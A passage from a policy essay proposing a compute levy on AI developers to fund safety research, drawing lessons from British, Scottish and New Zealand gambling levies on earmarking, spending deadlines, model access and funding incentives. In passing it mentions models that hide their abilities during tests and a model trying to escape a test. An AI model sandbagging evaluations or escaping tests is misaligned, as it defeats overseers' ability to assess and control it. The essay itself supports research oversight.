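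The permitted purposes are also broad. The Scottish Government's *Reducing gambling harms* describes £7.9 million of awards from its share. They include £967,000 for the national public health agency, partly to build data systems; £445,000 for a homelessness charity's work on gambling; and more than £45,000 for a service that befriends children in households affected by gambling. All of these fit the law and may be good uses of the money, but they show how many kinds of work a phrase like "associated harm" can cover.

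An AI law that earmarked money for "reducing harm from AI" would allow at least as wide a range of spending. A minister could spend it on retraining workers, preventing fraud or teaching children about chatbots, all of which would have more voter support than research on deceptive models. If a legislature wants a certain kind of technical safety research, it should write a minimum share for it into the statute. For example, it could reserve 60% of the proceeds for research on severe risks from advanced models and let the fund divide the rest.

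A fixed share may keep money in a field that has run out of good projects. Britain plans to review its gambling levy, including how the money is divided, by 2030. Five years is too long for AI, where a research method can become obsolete in months. An annual review could adjust the division within limits set by law, such as 50% to 70% for technical research.

Earmarking also doesn't stop a government from cutting its other spending on the same purpose. Suppose a government spends $300 million a year on AI safety research from general taxation, and a new levy brings in $1 billion. If the finance ministry cuts the original budget to $100 million, total spending rises by only $800 million. An auditor could trace every dollar of the levy to a safety project and still miss that a fifth of it had, in effect, paid for something else.

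A maintenance-of-effort rule would help discourage the government from cutting its own research spending, much as one for developers discourages them from cutting back to a minimum. The levy could lapse, or its rate could fall, if public spending on the same research dropped below its earlier level. The rule would be hard to enforce because the legislature could repeal it, but it would at least make the cut visible.

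### Deadlines for spending

A fast-growing levy can leave a safety fund with more money than it can use. Suppose a fund receives $1 billion in its first year and its receipts double annually. It spends $770 million in the first year, about the same proportion as the American states did, and can increase its spending by only 50% a year as it finds more researchers and projects.

| Year | Receipts | Spending | Unspent balance at end of year |
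|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.0bn | $0.77bn | $0.23bn |
| 2 | $2.0bn | $1.16bn | $1.08bn |
| 3 | $4.0bn | $1.73bn | $3.34bn |

After three years, the fund has more than doubled its annual spending but still holds nearly half of the money it has received. A finance minister short of cash would be tempted to spend the balance on other things, and developers would cite it as proof that the levy was too high.

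A spending deadline would push the fund to act, but a strict one would encourage it to give money to weak projects in the last weeks of each year. A better rule would require the fund to commit money within, say, two years of receiving it, and let it pay for a five-year research programme in stages. The law should also allow some reserve, since laboratories need to know that their grants will continue if receipts fall.

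If money left unspent at the deadline goes back to developers, they gain when the fund is slow, so they have a reason to delay the access and information its researchers need. If it goes to the treasury, ministers gain from obstructing the fund. The safest destination is probably another safety purpose that can use the money quickly, such as computing time for university researchers or more doctoral fellowships.

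### Access to frontier models

A levy funds researchers, but it does not oblige the companies that pay it to give them access to records or products. The new gambling research centre plans to explore how existing data could produce new evidence, but an operator's own records would be the best source on which features of an online game keep people betting.

AI researchers depend on companies even more, because a $10 million grant can't buy access that a developer refuses to give. Researchers can study what a model says to customers by using its public version. But to investigate whether it hides its abilities during tests, they may need to switch off some safeguards, look at its internal computations or train it further. They may also need earlier versions to find out when a problem first appeared.

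The law that creates a levy could therefore separately require the developers that pay it to give researchers access to their models. The fund would approve a project on its scientific merits, and an independent security team would decide what kind of access it needed and where the work should happen. A developer could object that a project would expose its model to theft, but not that the results might be embarrassing. It would get a limited time to check a paper for secrets before publication. Without such rules, developers would in practice choose the research, because they could admit friendly scientists and keep others waiting.

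The duty should also settle who pays for the computing. If a developer charges outside researchers its commercial price, part of the levy goes back to the company that paid it. Suppose the fund spends $600 million of a $1 billion budget on model access and computing from developers and their parent companies, which make a 40% margin on these sales. They would recover $240 million of the levy as profit. Researchers would also be reluctant to offend companies that supplied their tools and set the prices. The statute could require developers to provide access at cost and publish what they charged.

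Access should not entitle the fund's researchers to spread dangerous findings. Some work would have to stay in secure facilities, and the public would see only short summaries of it. The researchers' independence would then matter more, because outsiders would have to trust their judgment about evidence they could not see.

### Does the fund gain from the growth of AI?

A fund financed by a compute levy has a financial interest in more compute. If developers slow down, its income falls and it may have to lay off staff. Its managers could see a pause in AI development as a threat to their work, even if their own research showed that a pause was necessary. The scientists they fund might also hesitate to recommend one.

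The gambling levy works the same way. Each additional £100 million that customers lose to online operators raises another £1.1 million, including £220,000 for research. A campaign that persuaded people to gamble less would therefore cut the budget of the organisation that ran it. There is no evidence yet that this incentive has changed anyone's advice, but the levy is too new to tell.

More money is appropriate when there is more danger. If gambling losses grow, clinics will probably see more patients, and if developers train more powerful models, researchers will have more to study. Voluntary funding also makes recipients more dependent than a levy does, because a donor can stop funding a particular critic. Under a levy, a scientist who recommends a slowdown loses income only if the slowdown happens, and everyone else in the field shares the loss.

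The choice of who holds the money can further weaken the link between the recipient's future and the activity being levied. UKRI funds research in every subject, so the gambling levy is a minor part of its income, and its future hardly depends on how much people bet. An institute financed only by a compute levy would depend on compute to survive. This favours giving the money to a broad research funder, though a specialised institute might understand the subject better and act faster.

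The timing of the income is a harder problem. If developers slowed down to gain time for safety research, as Amodei has proposed, a compute levy would raise less money just when the fund was supposed to expand its work. A reserve worth a year's spending would cover a short slowdown but not a long one.

New Zealand's gambling levy suggests a better solution. According to the British consultation document, the country's Ministry of Health first pays for research, prevention and treatment from general taxation, and the Treasury then recovers the cost through a levy on the industry. The amount of gambling affects how the government divides that cost.

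To apply this to AI, the government would choose a budget and divide it by developers' total compute spending to get the levy rate. The table compares a levy set this way, for a $5 billion budget, with one fixed at 5%.

| Developers' total compute spending | Receipts from a fixed 5% levy | Rate that raises $5bn |
|---|---|---|
| $50bn, after a slowdown | $2.5bn | 10% |
| $100bn | $5bn | 5% |
| $400bn, after rapid growth | $20bn | 1.25% |

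A fund with a fixed budget receives the same amount during growth or a pause, and it doesn't accumulate money it can't use. But the rate developers pay would double after a slowdown, when some of them might be short of cash, so the law would need a maximum rate and the government would have to cover any shortfall that remained.

New Zealand's formula also takes account of harm, because it uses the number of people who seek treatment as well as how much players spend. An AI version could charge each developer this share of the budget:

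w × its share of compute + (1 − w) × its share of serious incidents,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. If one developer had 60% of the compute and 20% of the incidents, and w were one half, it would pay 40% of the budget. This rewards careful companies, but only if the count of incidents is reliable. People with gambling problems seek treatment themselves, while an AI developer may be the only one who knows that its model tried to escape from a test. Charging for reported incidents would then penalise the most honest developer, so until outsiders can detect incidents independently, compute is the safer way to divide the bill.

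A fixed budget would soon be too small, and an annual vote on it would let developers lobby for cuts every year. The legislature could instead ask a body with no income from the levy to recommend a budget, based on the risks and on how much good research was going unfunded. The recommendation would take effect unless the legislature voted to change it. The scientists on that body would need to earn their living outside the fund, which is difficult in a field where most of the money comes from developers or from a levy on them.
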